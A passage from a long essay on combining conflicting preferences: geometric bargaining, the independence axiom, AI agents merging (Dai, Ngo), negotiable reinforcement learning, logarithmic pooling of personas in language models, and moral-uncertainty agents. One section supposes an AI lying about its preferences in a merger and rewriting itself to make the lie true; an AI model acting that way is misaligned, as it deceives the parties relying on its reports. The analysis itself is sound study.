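(*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅)^(2/3) × (5 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ − *p*₃ − *p*₄ − *p*₅)^(1/3).

She should work first in the worlds where work does the most good. Cubing the formula makes the options easier to compare. Working full time in worlds 4 and 5 gives 9² × 3 = 243, adding world 3 gives 12² × 2 = 288, and adding world 2 gives 14² × 1 = 196. The best plan is to work full time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and play full time in worlds 1 and 2.

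Garrabrant thinks this treats the wish to play unfairly. Her wish to save the world is equally satisfied whichever world she saves, but her wish to play is a wish to play *here*. In world 5, it is no comfort to her that she would have been playing in world 1. He therefore splits the wish to play into five parts, one for each world, with a weight of one-fifteenth each. Raised to the fifteenth power, the formula becomes

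*S*^10 × (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅),

where *S* is the total good done, *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅. At the peak, a little more work in any world must raise the logarithm of the first factor as fast as it lowers the logarithm of that world's play:

10*i*/*S* = 1/(1 − *p*ᵢ), so *i*(1 − *p*ᵢ) = *S*/10.

The right-hand side is the same for every world. Adding the five equations gives 15 − *S* = *S*/2, so *S* = 10 and *i*(1 − *p*ᵢ) = 1. In world *i*, she therefore spends (*i* − 1)/*i* of her time helping.

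| World | Time spent helping if play is one part | Time spent helping if play is five parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |
| Total good done | 12 | 10 |

Dividing the wish to play reduces the good she does by a sixth, and in return she gets some time to play in every world.

She would also do 10 units of good if she spent two-thirds of her time helping in every world. The bargain gives her more play in total, about 2.28 worlds' worth instead of 1.67. But she plays for a quarter of her time in world 4 and a fifth in world 5, less than the third that a fixed split would give her. If the wish to play were guaranteed a third of her time in each world, no trade would be possible, because the helping part would get nothing in return for shorter hours in worlds 1 and 2. Garrabrant's result depends on setting each part's zero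 point at no play.

It also depends on the five worlds being fairly similar. If work did ten times as much good in each world as in the one before, under the formula she would play all the time in worlds 1 to 3, work 8 per cent of the time in world 4, and work 91 per cent of the time in world 5. One reader who solved the general case likewise found that when opportunities to do good are very unequal, most versions of a person should play all the time or work nearly all the time. He suggested that someone unsure whether her opportunities were above average could still divide her time according to how likely she thought that was, though he wasn't certain this step was sound.

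Another reader asked how she could trust her counterparts in other worlds to keep the bargain. This is easy for the one in world 1, who only has to play video games, but the one in world 5 has to work for 80 per cent of her time and nobody will hold her to it.

The number of parts is also open to dispute. Garrabrant allows ordinary averaging within a part, where the agent can sacrifice one desire for another, and multiplies only across parts. He warns that if the parts are too small, the agent may do a little of everything and never really maximise anything. In the example, though, whether she gets any games in world 5 depends on whether play counts as one part or five.

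### Can a fuller description save the axiom?

One critic argued that Alice and Bob don't violate independence if we describe their outcomes properly. Atlanta after a missed job is a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never a job, so the couple can give these outcomes different utilities. They then have an ordinary utility function that refers only to events in the world.

The description of each outcome also has to include the probability that Bob would get the job, as in "Atlanta after an 80 per cent chance of California". When he doesn't get it, the couple go to Boston if his chance was 30 per cent and to Atlanta if it was 80 per cent. He applied and was turned down in both cases, so a description of the events alone wouldn't distinguish them.

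Bradley and Stefánsson are willing to include chances in outcomes in this way, but they don't think a defender of fairness has to. The axiom then rules out much less, because if an outcome can include the lottery that led to it, almost any change of preference between lotteries can count as a preference between different outcomes. The couple can then be called expected utility maximisers, but independence no longer requires them to choose Boston.

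### Paying for Boston

Another critic pointed out that both would do better if Bob could compensate Alice. Suppose a point of utility is worth 10,000 dollars to each of them. If the job falls through, they could go to Boston and Bob could pay Alice 20,000 dollars. She would then have 4 points instead of the 3 she gets in Atlanta, and he would have 2 instead of 1.

If the couple can pay each other any amount, then under the Nash formula they pick the city with the highest total and share that total equally. Their choice of city then satisfies independence, and the payments make the outcome fair.

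*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post on LessWrong, gives a more extreme example. Alice and Bob have 100 tokens to divide. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for 10 million dollars. Without side payments, the Nash solution gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets 500 million dollars. If Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice, they have a billion dollars to share.

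The post recommends half each, because neither can get the billion without the other's agreement. One commenter objected that Alice would also get half if she could exchange tokens at Bob's rate, so this split doesn't reward being able to exchange them well. Another thought a purely rational Alice shouldn't expect more than a dollar, the most she could make from the tokens herself. With payments, the two can work out how to get the most money, but they still have to agree on what is fair.

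Garrabrant accepts that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and then compensate whoever loses out. He chose a large decision as his example because compensation would be difficult. Many couples also share their money, so a payment from Bob to Alice might change nothing. Within one person, money can't compensate a wish to play video games. Extra time can, but time is what the parts were already bargaining over.

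### A preference or a procedure?

The critic who proposed compensation also objected to calling the couple's rule a preference. Two people may have good practical reasons to use an inefficient procedure, such as being unable to check each other's claims. On this view, their rule belongs with voting systems and contracts and is no reason to reject the VNM axioms for rational preferences. The critic cited Harsanyi's theorem as proof that only a weighted sum can represent what a group prefers.

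Garrabrant asked in reply why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. This is a fair question for anyone who thinks Bob is himself made up of competing desires. The appeal to Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because the theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence, which is the point in dispute.

The distinction still matters in practice. Alice can leave Bob if she thinks the plan is unfair, so he has a reason to accept terms that a maximiser would reject. A wish to play video games can't leave over an unfair plan, so a person who divides her time fairly between her desires needs some other reason to do so, such as the thought that each desire has a claim of its own.

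### When does the plan begin?

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, raises a problem that payments and labels don't address. He criticises the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone whose expected well-being is lower. On this view, you apply a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's expected well-being, then add up the results. The logarithm is such a function, so Garrabrant's rule with equal weights is one version of the view.

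Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin and then choose between 10 units of utility each and an unequal option. After heads, the unequal option gives Alice 14 and Bob 7, and after tails it gives Bob 14 and Alice 7. If they maximise the product of their utilities, they choose equality whichever way the coin lands, since 10 × 10 = 100 and 14 × 7 = 98. But before the toss, a plan to always take the unequal option would give each of them an expected 10.5 units, so applying the product rule after the toss makes both of their prospects worse. A couple who added their utilities would take the unequal option in either case, because 21 is more than 20.

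They can avoid the loss by choosing a policy before the toss and keeping to it, as Garrabrant recommends. One of Gustafsson's two objections is that this defeats the purpose of giving priority to the worse off. Once the coin lands heads, Bob knows that he will fall from 10 to 7 so that Alice can rise from 10 to 14, and the toss that was supposed to make this fair is already over.

Any starting point for the policy also seems arbitrary. If each person counts from the first choice they ever faced, the loss can return when Alice makes one of the choices and Bob makes the other. If everyone counts from the beginning of time, the rule requires expected well-being for people who might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had any.

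Where Alice and Bob live can depend on the starting point they use. Suppose Bob's chance of the California job was 20 per cent when he applied and rose to 80 per cent after a good interview. If they make their policy after the interview, the fallback is Atlanta. If they make it when he applies, the fallback is Boston, even if the interview goes well. They could count from their wedding day, when they first pooled their lives, but his chance of getting this job was probably tiny then. Unless they already expected Bob to do much better than Alice in other ways, they would end up in Boston under a policy from that day.

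## Two agents merging into one: coalitions with and without a shared utility function

Two AI systems might cooperate more closely than Alice and Bob can, by merging into a single agent. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested this in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an online mailing list. Companies that trade with each other have to haggle, enforce contracts and guess at what the other side is hiding. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to watch managers who may serve their own interests. Dai thought AIs could avoid that problem too. They would build a third AI that maximised a weighted average of their utility functions, check its design during construction, and transfer all their information and property to it. He thought a whole society of AIs might merge into one agent this way.

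### Paperclips or staples

Within two months Dai found a case where such a merger fails. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he imagines two AIs, one whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips and one whose only goal is to fill it with staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its product takes up at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could score 0, for example if they ruin each other in a war. Proportional division fails too, because both score 0 if each gets half the universe.

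Suppose that an AI in sole control could have either a 90 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip target or an 80 per cent chance of reaching the staple target. In a war, each side would have a 30 per cent chance of reaching its target.

| Arrangement | Chance of reaching paperclip target | Chance of reaching staple target |
|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 30% |
| Successor that adds the two utilities | 90% | 0% |
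| Successor that gives staples a quarter more weight | 0% | 80% |
| Fair coin toss, then a successor with the winner's goal | 45% | 40% |

A successor that added the two utilities would make only paperclips, because that target is slightly easier to reach, so the staple maker would rather fight. Changing the weights doesn't help. If staples have more than 9/8 the weight of paperclips, the successor makes only staples and the paperclip maker refuses to merge. At exactly 9/8 the successor is indifferent, and neither agent knows what the successor would do.

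A reader of Dai's example proposed that both AIs hand their power to a successor that pursues only one of the two goals, chosen by tossing a coin both trust. Dai thought each side would insist on close to an even chance, but what a side will accept depends on how it would do in a war. If the paperclip maker had a 60 per cent chance of winning and the staple maker 20 per cent, they could agree on any coin that chose paperclips with a probability between two-thirds and three-quarters.

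Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the merged AI were irrational, because as a pair they prefer a lottery to each of its possible results, which violates the independence axiom. This is less worrying when a coin toss settles the lottery before anyone builds the successor, because the successor then has one goal and maximises it in the ordinary way.

### Why a single scale may be too rigid

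Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued in 2025 that problems like this count against the weighted sum itself. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility that rises linearly with the amount of cake they get. As with the rent and the piano lessons, a merged agent that maximises a weighted sum gives one of them everything, unless the weights are equal. If they are equal, the smallest bribe could move all the cake from one to the other. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the deal. Dai's AIs avoid that danger because they no longer control anything after the merger, whereas people, companies and the parts of a mind usually survive a merger.

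Alice and Bob may also want the merged agent to care about fairness between them, and no weighted sum of their two utilities includes that. Ngo thinks this makes merging risky when they can't foresee every choice the agent will face.

He also complains that Alice usually has to ask Bob what he wants, and Bob can lie. If the merged agent gives the cake to whoever reports the higher utility per slice, and the true figures are 5 for Alice and 6 for Bob, Alice can report 7. Bob can then report 8, and soon the agent can't learn from the reports who likes cake more.

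Ngo therefore wants merging agents to adopt a procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each side does best by following it honestly. His model is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a cake into two pieces that she values equally, she gets half the value by her own standards whichever piece Bob takes, and Bob gets at least half by his. Nobody has to compare their utilities or believe anyone's report. Even this procedure leaves room for strategy. If Alice knows that Bob cares only about the icing, she can cut a small piece with slightly more than half the icing and keep the rest of the cake.

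Other simple procedures give each part sole charge of one kind of decision, pick a part at random for each decision, or let one part choose who decides. The parts would bargain over which procedure to adopt. Ngo thinks this is more practical than bargaining over outcomes, which would require them to list every situation they might face. He says they could still, in principle, use the Nash bargaining solution to choose among procedures.

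Ngo calls the result coalitional agency. His earlier post *Coalitional agency* applies the idea to one mind whose goals change as it learns. Its example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who later decides that neither exists. He could drop the goal or replace it with a nearby one, such as avoiding torture while alive. Ngo treats this as a negotiation between the old goals and a general wish for a simpler, more systematic set of goals. An early goal can keep its influence over a much cleverer later self if it secured that influence in time.

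This account assumes that goals can bargain and protect their own interests, which Ngo admits is speculative, especially for small, simple goals. It also needs a way to make the bargains binding. *Coalitional agency* suggests that someone who breaks her past self's promises has no reason to expect her future self to keep hers. That gives her a motive to keep promises in general, but a much weaker one to keep a promise that now looks like a serious mistake.

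### Markets for beliefs, auctions for actions and votes for values

Ngo also approaches coalitional agency from active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and, when a prediction is wrong, can either revise it or act to make it true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction held so firmly that acting is easier than revising it. Ngo defines a part as a cluster of beliefs and goals that roughly fit together. He asks how parts could settle their conflicts without any gaining by deception, and suggests a different method for each kind of conflict.

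For beliefs, he suggests a prediction market. Suppose Alice and Bob merge their bakeries. Alice's half of the business puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80 per cent, and Bob's half puts it at 40 per cent. They trade a contract that pays one dollar if it rains. If they have equal budgets and both follow the Kelly betting rule, the price settles at 60 cents, and the merged bakery can treat 60 per cent as its own belief. If it rains, Alice's half ends up with twice as much money as Bob's, and so twice as much influence on the next price.

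Choosing actions needs another method, because a plan usually works only as a whole. Someone can profit by correctly predicting any one detail of a street stall's opening, but running the stall requires the van, the oven and the staff on the same morning. Ngo suggests an auction in which parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. If Alice's half expects the stall to earn 300 dollars, it has no reason to bid more, because it would expect to lose money if it won. A reader objected that a part might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later.

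Disagreements about values are harder to settle than disagreements about tomorrow's weather, because no outcome will show whether the bakery should spend its profits on higher wages or cheaper bread. Ngo suggests a vote, and favours the proportional chances voting that Newberry and Ord use in their parliament. The merged agent could then score each plan by how closely its likely results match the chances the vote produced. Ngo concedes that when the agent's parts can bargain, this kind of vote rewards those that start from extreme positions.

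The whole agent can then have beliefs (the market prices) and goals (the result of the vote). Ngo hypothesises that maximisers bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like this, but he has no proof and calls the work vague and tentative.

### Does every efficient merger maximise a sum?

One critic replied that two merging AIs, Alice and Bob, would still end up with a weighted sum. They should choose an efficient merger, meaning one where neither can gain unless the other loses. Each possible merger is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because they can toss a biased coin to choose between any two mergers, every point on the line between two available points is also available, which makes the region of available points convex. At any efficient point on the region's edge, a straight line can therefore touch the region without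 cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights of a sum that the point maximises.

If the edge is curved, the line touches it at one point and no coin is needed. For example, if each side's utility is the square root of its share of the cake, equal weights give each side half, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 69 per cent. If the edge is flat, every point on it ties, and the sides toss a coin to reach the one they agreed on. The paperclip and staple makers need the coin because their efficient mergers lie on a straight line from a 90 per cent chance of paperclips to an 80 per cent chance of staples. The critic expected realistic preferences to produce curved edges, so that merging agents would rarely need the coin.

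Another critic thought Ngo had underrated maximising the sum of utilities, even when the utilities are linear. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 dollars to spend on cake. It is equally likely that Alice's favourite cake will cost 1 dollar and Bob's 2, or the reverse. If they always divide the money equally, each gets either 5 cakes or 2.5, an average of 3.75. If they maximise the sum of their utilities, they spend everything on the cheaper cake, so each gets either 10 cakes or none, an average of 5. Both should agree to this before they know the prices.

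Ngo agreed with that reasoning but thought the deal would collapse under slightly more realistic conditions. Each side would have a reason to misreport what its cake cost. Bob would have a reason to leave once he learned that he would never get another cake. A friend of Alice's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice ate them, which would redirect Bob's money to her.

He replies to the argument from the graph with the example of a marriage. If a husband makes some decisions and his wife makes others, their choices will sometimes clash, and the couple will fall short of the efficient edge. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything, with full regard for the other's utility. But the other would be foolish to agree, because nothing would force the one in charge to keep caring about the other's utility. Couples and countries therefore accept some waste to keep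 power divided.

AIs might escape the problem by building their successor together, with each watching every step. Ngo thinks this works only if an AI's goals are written down somewhere in its code, which they aren't if the AI is built from an uninterpretable neural network. An AI could also lie about its preferences to get a better deal, then rewrite itself to make the lie true. For example, it might claim that it gets furious without cake in order to win a larger share. The other side could check the AI's training records to see what it used to want, though Ngo doubts that an AI can reliably detect deception by another AI as intelligent as itself.

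The critics are right about agents who can verify each other's goals and enforce a deal. Ngo has a good case about all other agents. But if the two sides can toss a coin between procedures they both trust, the same graph applies to those procedures, and an efficient one maximises some weighted sum of what the two sides expect to get from it. That sum explains why they adopted the procedure, but an observer who saw only the agent's later choices might find no utility function that fits them.

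One critic also worried that if simple maximisers can merge quickly and easily, people and other agents will hurry to simplify their own goals before they understand them. Ngo compares this to kingdoms that united through royal marriages because a royal family's interests were much easier to combine than a whole country's. He is hopeful that agents will coordinate to resist the pressure to simplify, since few of them want simpler goals and there is plenty in the universe to share.

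### Shifting the weights towards whoever was right

Dai's second example involves AIs that disagree about the facts. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 units of utility if spent elsewhere, and each AI values the contents at 3. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. An AI acting alone would try its guess, because the expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. If they merged and averaged their beliefs, the new AI would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. It would expect only 1.35 from an attempt and would leave the safe alone, so both AIs would refuse to merge.

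Critch worked out what the two sides should do instead in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch and Russell illustrate the result in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) with a robot that divides a cake for Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

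No robot that keeps fixed weights after seeing the cake can match this. If Alice has less than a third of the weight, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake, and if she has more than two-thirds, it always gives the whole cake to her. Between those weights, it cuts the cake in half. At exactly a third or two-thirds, it can choose between two of these results, but one person still expects no more than 20.

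To be efficient, the robot must take into account how well each person predicted what it has seen. At each step it maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

*w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights the two people agreed at the start. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities of the robot's observations so far, given its actions, under each person's original beliefs. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are their expected utilities from the robot's next action, each based on that person's own beliefs. If the cake is red and the starting weights were equal, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 per cent of the total weight, which is more than two-thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

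Whether the robot splits the cake depends on how much Alice and Bob disagree. If Alice had been only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob 60 per cent sure of green, she would have 60 per cent of the weight after a red cake, and the robot would still cut the cake in half. Both would do better this way, because a bet on the colour would give each an expected 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 from sharing.

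The proof starts from the same graph as before, except that each person calculates expected utility from their own beliefs. An efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of those expectations as they stand on the day the two people sign. Critch and Russell show that this is equivalent to serving one imaginary person who is unsure which of two possibilities is correct. In one, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is what matters, and in the other the same is true of Bob. Evidence for Alice's view of the world is then also evidence that her utility is the one that matters. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation can favour one over the other, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) later presented the result at a machine-learning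 conference.

Critch thinks this might explain why some people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions. Suppose someone's mind contains several packages of beliefs and values and acts efficiently on behalf of them all. When events support the beliefs in one package, its values gain influence, and she might experience the change as a moral discovery. This is a guess about psychology, and it gives her no reason to think the discovery is true, since being right about the colour of a cake isn't evidence about who deserves it.

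Suppose the robot divides ten cakes, Alice and Bob each repeat their earlier prediction for every cake, and all ten turn out to be red. Each red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by nine, so her weight ends up about 3.5 billion times his. Bob accepted this risk because he expected to win, but by then he has a strong reason to back out. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties stay willing to honour them once the bets are settled.

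The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Giving everything to Alice for ever is efficient, as Critch points out, but Bob would never agree to it. The two still have to bargain over the weights, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well they could do without a deal, and perhaps to misreport their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that each knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him, and might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows.

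Ngo takes the result as evidence that bargaining agents would end up with something like a prediction market. But the safe example shows a drawback of letting each side use its own beliefs. If the merged AI judges each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, and promises the contents to whichever AI is right, it tries both combinations, because each side expects 2.7 units instead of 2. At most one guess can be right, so if the two AIs' utilities are comparable, they have given up 4 units to gain at most 3. Both agreed to the plan in advance, but only because each was confident that the other was wrong. Mongin and Pivato warn about this kind of agreement in their objection to Harsanyi's theorem.

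### When every part gains from pooling

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) use a simpler model in which an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the agent gives high probability to the outcomes it favours. Its welfare from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, so an outcome it gave a probability of 0.90 scores −0.105, and one it gave 0.03 scores −3.51.

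Several such parts can combine into a whole in two standard ways. The linear pool takes the weighted average of their probabilities. The logarithmic pool raises each part's probability for an outcome to the power of that part's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^*β*₂ / *Z*,

where *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the weights and *Z* does the rescaling. The product resembles Garrabrant's geometric rule, but it multiplies the probabilities of single outcomes instead of the parts' expected utilities. Taking logarithms turns it into a weighted sum of the parts' scores. The logarithmic pool therefore adds up utilities, much as Harsanyi's theorem recommends. Unlike a maximiser, though, the whole doesn't always pick the outcome with the highest total. It picks each outcome with a probability that rises with the total.

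A part gains from joining if its expected score is higher when outcomes come from the pool than when they come from its own distribution. Consider two parts with equal weights and three possible outcomes:

| Source of outcomes | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 alone | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | −0.386 for part 1 |
| Part 2 alone | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | −0.386 for part 2 |
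| Linear pool | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 | −0.403 for each |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.908 | −0.381 for each |

The logarithmic pool assigns each of the first two outcomes the square root of 0.07 × 0.03, which is 0.0458, and keeps the third at 0.90. These three values add up to 0.992, and dividing by that total raises the third outcome's probability to 0.908. Both parts gain because the pool moves some probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favour.

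Lee and colleagues show that a part's gain is equal to

(spread of the part) − (spread of the pool) − (distance of the pool from the part).

Spread here is Shannon entropy, which is high when many outcomes are likely, and distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. In the example, the logarithmic pool has 0.014 less spread than the parts, and the distance between it and each part is 0.008, so the gain is about 0.006.

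By the same formula, a linear pool can never make one part better off without making another worse off. The average of several distributions is at least as spread out as those distributions are on average, so the weighted average of the parts' gains can't be positive. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictator lottery, in which a part may do very badly if the draw picks another part with opposite aims.

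With only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails as well. Suppose one part gives outcome A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. Pooling them with equal weights gives A a probability of about 0.79. The second part gains 0.08 because it favours A, but the first loses 0.25. If the parts had favoured opposite outcomes, both would have lost. When two parts differ, the pooled probability always lies between theirs, so at least one of them loses.

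Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, the parts can all gain, for any number of parts and any weights, as long as no part has all the weight. Their construction resembles the example, in that each part is nearly certain of one shared outcome and leaves a small chance for a private favourite. This kind of disagreement is rather special. If the third outcome in the example had a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.90, and the parts gave the other two 0.35 and 0.15 in opposite orders, pooling would lower each part's expected score from −0.999 to −1.066. Some sets of parts can't all gain under any weights. A woman torn between her brother's rent and her piano lessons may well be closer to these cases than to the 0.90 example.

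A member can also gain from a pool while one of its own parts loses. For example, joining a team may be good for a man overall but bad for his desire to sleep. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen even when splitting the member into its parts leaves the pool unchanged. Whether a coalition benefits everyone therefore depends on how finely we divide its members.

### From probability distributions to neural networks

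The paper is about language models, which give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network gives each token a score, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. If several components inside the network contribute to the scores, adding their contributions is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the logarithmic pool matches this last step exactly. Developers also train these networks to give high log probability to human-written text, which is Lee and colleagues' reason for using log probability as welfare.

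That second step is much less secure. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 per cent chance needn't want it to rain, and training a network to predict text doesn't by itself make it prefer likely text. Developers also train chatbots with rewards based on human judgements, which is a different objective. The standard of comparison is odd too, because both parts in the example would score −0.105 if outcome 3 happened every time, far better than the pool or either part alone. A part that only maximised its welfare would always choose outcome 3 and have no reason to pool.

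Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. People have reported that once developers train a model to be helpful, users can find it easier to provoke the opposite behaviour. In the paper's version, a model's behaviour is the logarithmic pool of several personas, and someone increases the weight of a benevolent one. If the model's overall behaviour must stay almost the same, either an opposing persona has to gain weight or other benevolent ones have to lose it. The theorem makes this precise for small changes. If developers instead let the overall behaviour change as much as the benevolent persona would change it, no opposing persona has to gain weight.

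They also prove that, for a given small change to the model's probability distribution, bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it can reduce the chance of bad outputs more than strengthening the benevolent persona alone. They present their analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified such personas in any particular model.

Finding a set of parts that pools to a network's output wouldn't show that the network contains those parts either. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is the logarithmic pool of some set of different distributions, and that the set can be any size from two up. The output of a network with no internal factions could therefore still be decomposed in infinitely many ways, so evidence for real factions would have to come from inside the network.

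## Reinforcement-learning agents with several moral theories

A programmer can build an agent from parts whose values are known, rather than search a finished network for parts. Programmers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward.

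Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) gave each moral theory its own reward and compared ways for one agent to act on all the theories.

### Trolleys on a grid

The agents move around small grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley advances one square at each step and hits *X* people if the agent does nothing. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley changes track and hits one bystander instead. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −*X*. Deontology counts only harm the agent causes, so switching still scores −1 but doing nothing scores 0.

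The simplest method is MEC, in which the reward is the credence-weighted sum of the two scores. If *X* is 5, an MEC agent switches when its credence in utilitarianism is above 20 per cent. Changing deontology's −1 to −10 doesn't alter how it ranks the two acts, but the agent then switches only when its credence in utilitarianism is above 71 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and found that this arbitrary choice of scale strongly affected the agents' behaviour.

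They therefore adopted a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. They imagined an electorate in which each theory's share of the voters equals its credence and every voter has the same budget of votes.

Credence multiplies the votes rather than the budget, which avoids one form of the counting problem. If credence scaled the budgets instead, and votes had a quadratic cost, a budget of 0.6 would buy √0.6 = 0.77 votes. With budgets of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, utilitarianism would win by 0.77 to 0.63. But if deontology were split into two versions that agree about trolleys, each with a budget of 0.2, together they would buy 0.89 votes and win.

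A lottery that picks which theory to follow at each step would also give theories influence in proportion to their credence. Ecoffet and Lehman object that some theory with 0.1 per cent credence might favour shutting down the internet for ever. If one did, the agent would have about a 63 per cent chance of shutting it down within 1,000 steps.

### Spending a budget of votes

In Nash voting, the first of their two main methods, each theory has its own neural network, which learns how to vote. At every step, each network votes for or against each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each vote uses up part of a budget that has to last the whole episode. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is different from the Nash bargaining solution.

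On the basic trolley problem, the agent always followed the theory with the higher credence, whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. Neither voting network had a later decision to save votes for, so each used its whole budget however little was at stake. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode, with an unknown number of people in the second, the networks began to save votes when the first problem was minor, so the stakes had some effect on the agent's choice.

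A second grid offers a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

Switching is nearly the best option on both theories when *X* is large, but under Nash voting the agent almost never chose it. The network for the theory with more credence could put all its votes on its preferred option, and the other could not outvote it. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the networks without information about which of three theories they were voting against, and the agent sometimes compromised. Some of the failure to compromise therefore comes from training each network against a known opponent. Delegates in a moral parliament avoid this problem only if they are less certain of the result, and Bostrom's imaginary lottery was meant to create that uncertainty.

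### Rescaling the theories

Variance voting prevents the networks from voting tactically. Each theory's vote for an action is the total future score expected under that theory if the agent takes the action, normalised for variance. The normalisation is the same as in the small donor's case, but adapted to a series of decisions. The agent weights each vote by its credence in the theory and takes the action with the highest total.

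Ecoffet and Lehman divide each theory's scores by their spread averaged over all the situations the agent encounters, so a trolley that threatens ten people produces a stronger utilitarian vote than one that threatens two. If they instead divided by the spread within each situation, every theory's preference between two options would be equally strong, and the stakes would again be irrelevant.

Reducing the basic problem to a single choice, with *X* spread evenly between 1 and 10 as in their training, gives an idea of the sizes involved. The table shows how much credence in utilitarianism the agent needs before it switches:

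| People in danger | Nash voting | Variance voting | Variance voting with a "doomsday" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% | 78% |

In the problem with three actions, the trained agent chose the compromise when its credences were fairly similar, and did so more often as *X* rose.

The last column shows where variance voting fails. Ecoffet and Lehman added an action that harms a huge number of people, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never took this action, but adding it weakened utilitarianism's vote on everything else, just as option D weakened one theory's vote in the earlier example of normalised scores. In many cases the agent stopped switching. Nash voting was unaffected. The agent could ignore any option that is worse on every theory, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest for bargaining,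 but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to harder cases.

The average spread creates a similar problem even without a doomsday option. If *X* ranged up to 100 in training instead of 10, the credence needed to save ten people would rise from 37 to 86 per cent. The agent's decision about these ten people would then depend on how many people it might have met elsewhere.

Ecoffet and Lehman connect the two failures to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Any deterministic voting system that isn't a dictatorship must sometimes choose an option that every voter likes less than another, or let an irrelevant extra option change the result. Variance voting avoids the first fault but has the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting has the first and avoids the second. They don't call either method the best.

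Once the spreads are fixed, variance voting is a weighted sum. Proportional say only determines the weights, with each theory's weight equal to its credence divided by its spread. An agent that uses variance voting therefore maximises expected utility if each of its theories ranks options by expected utility.

### A lie that achieves nothing

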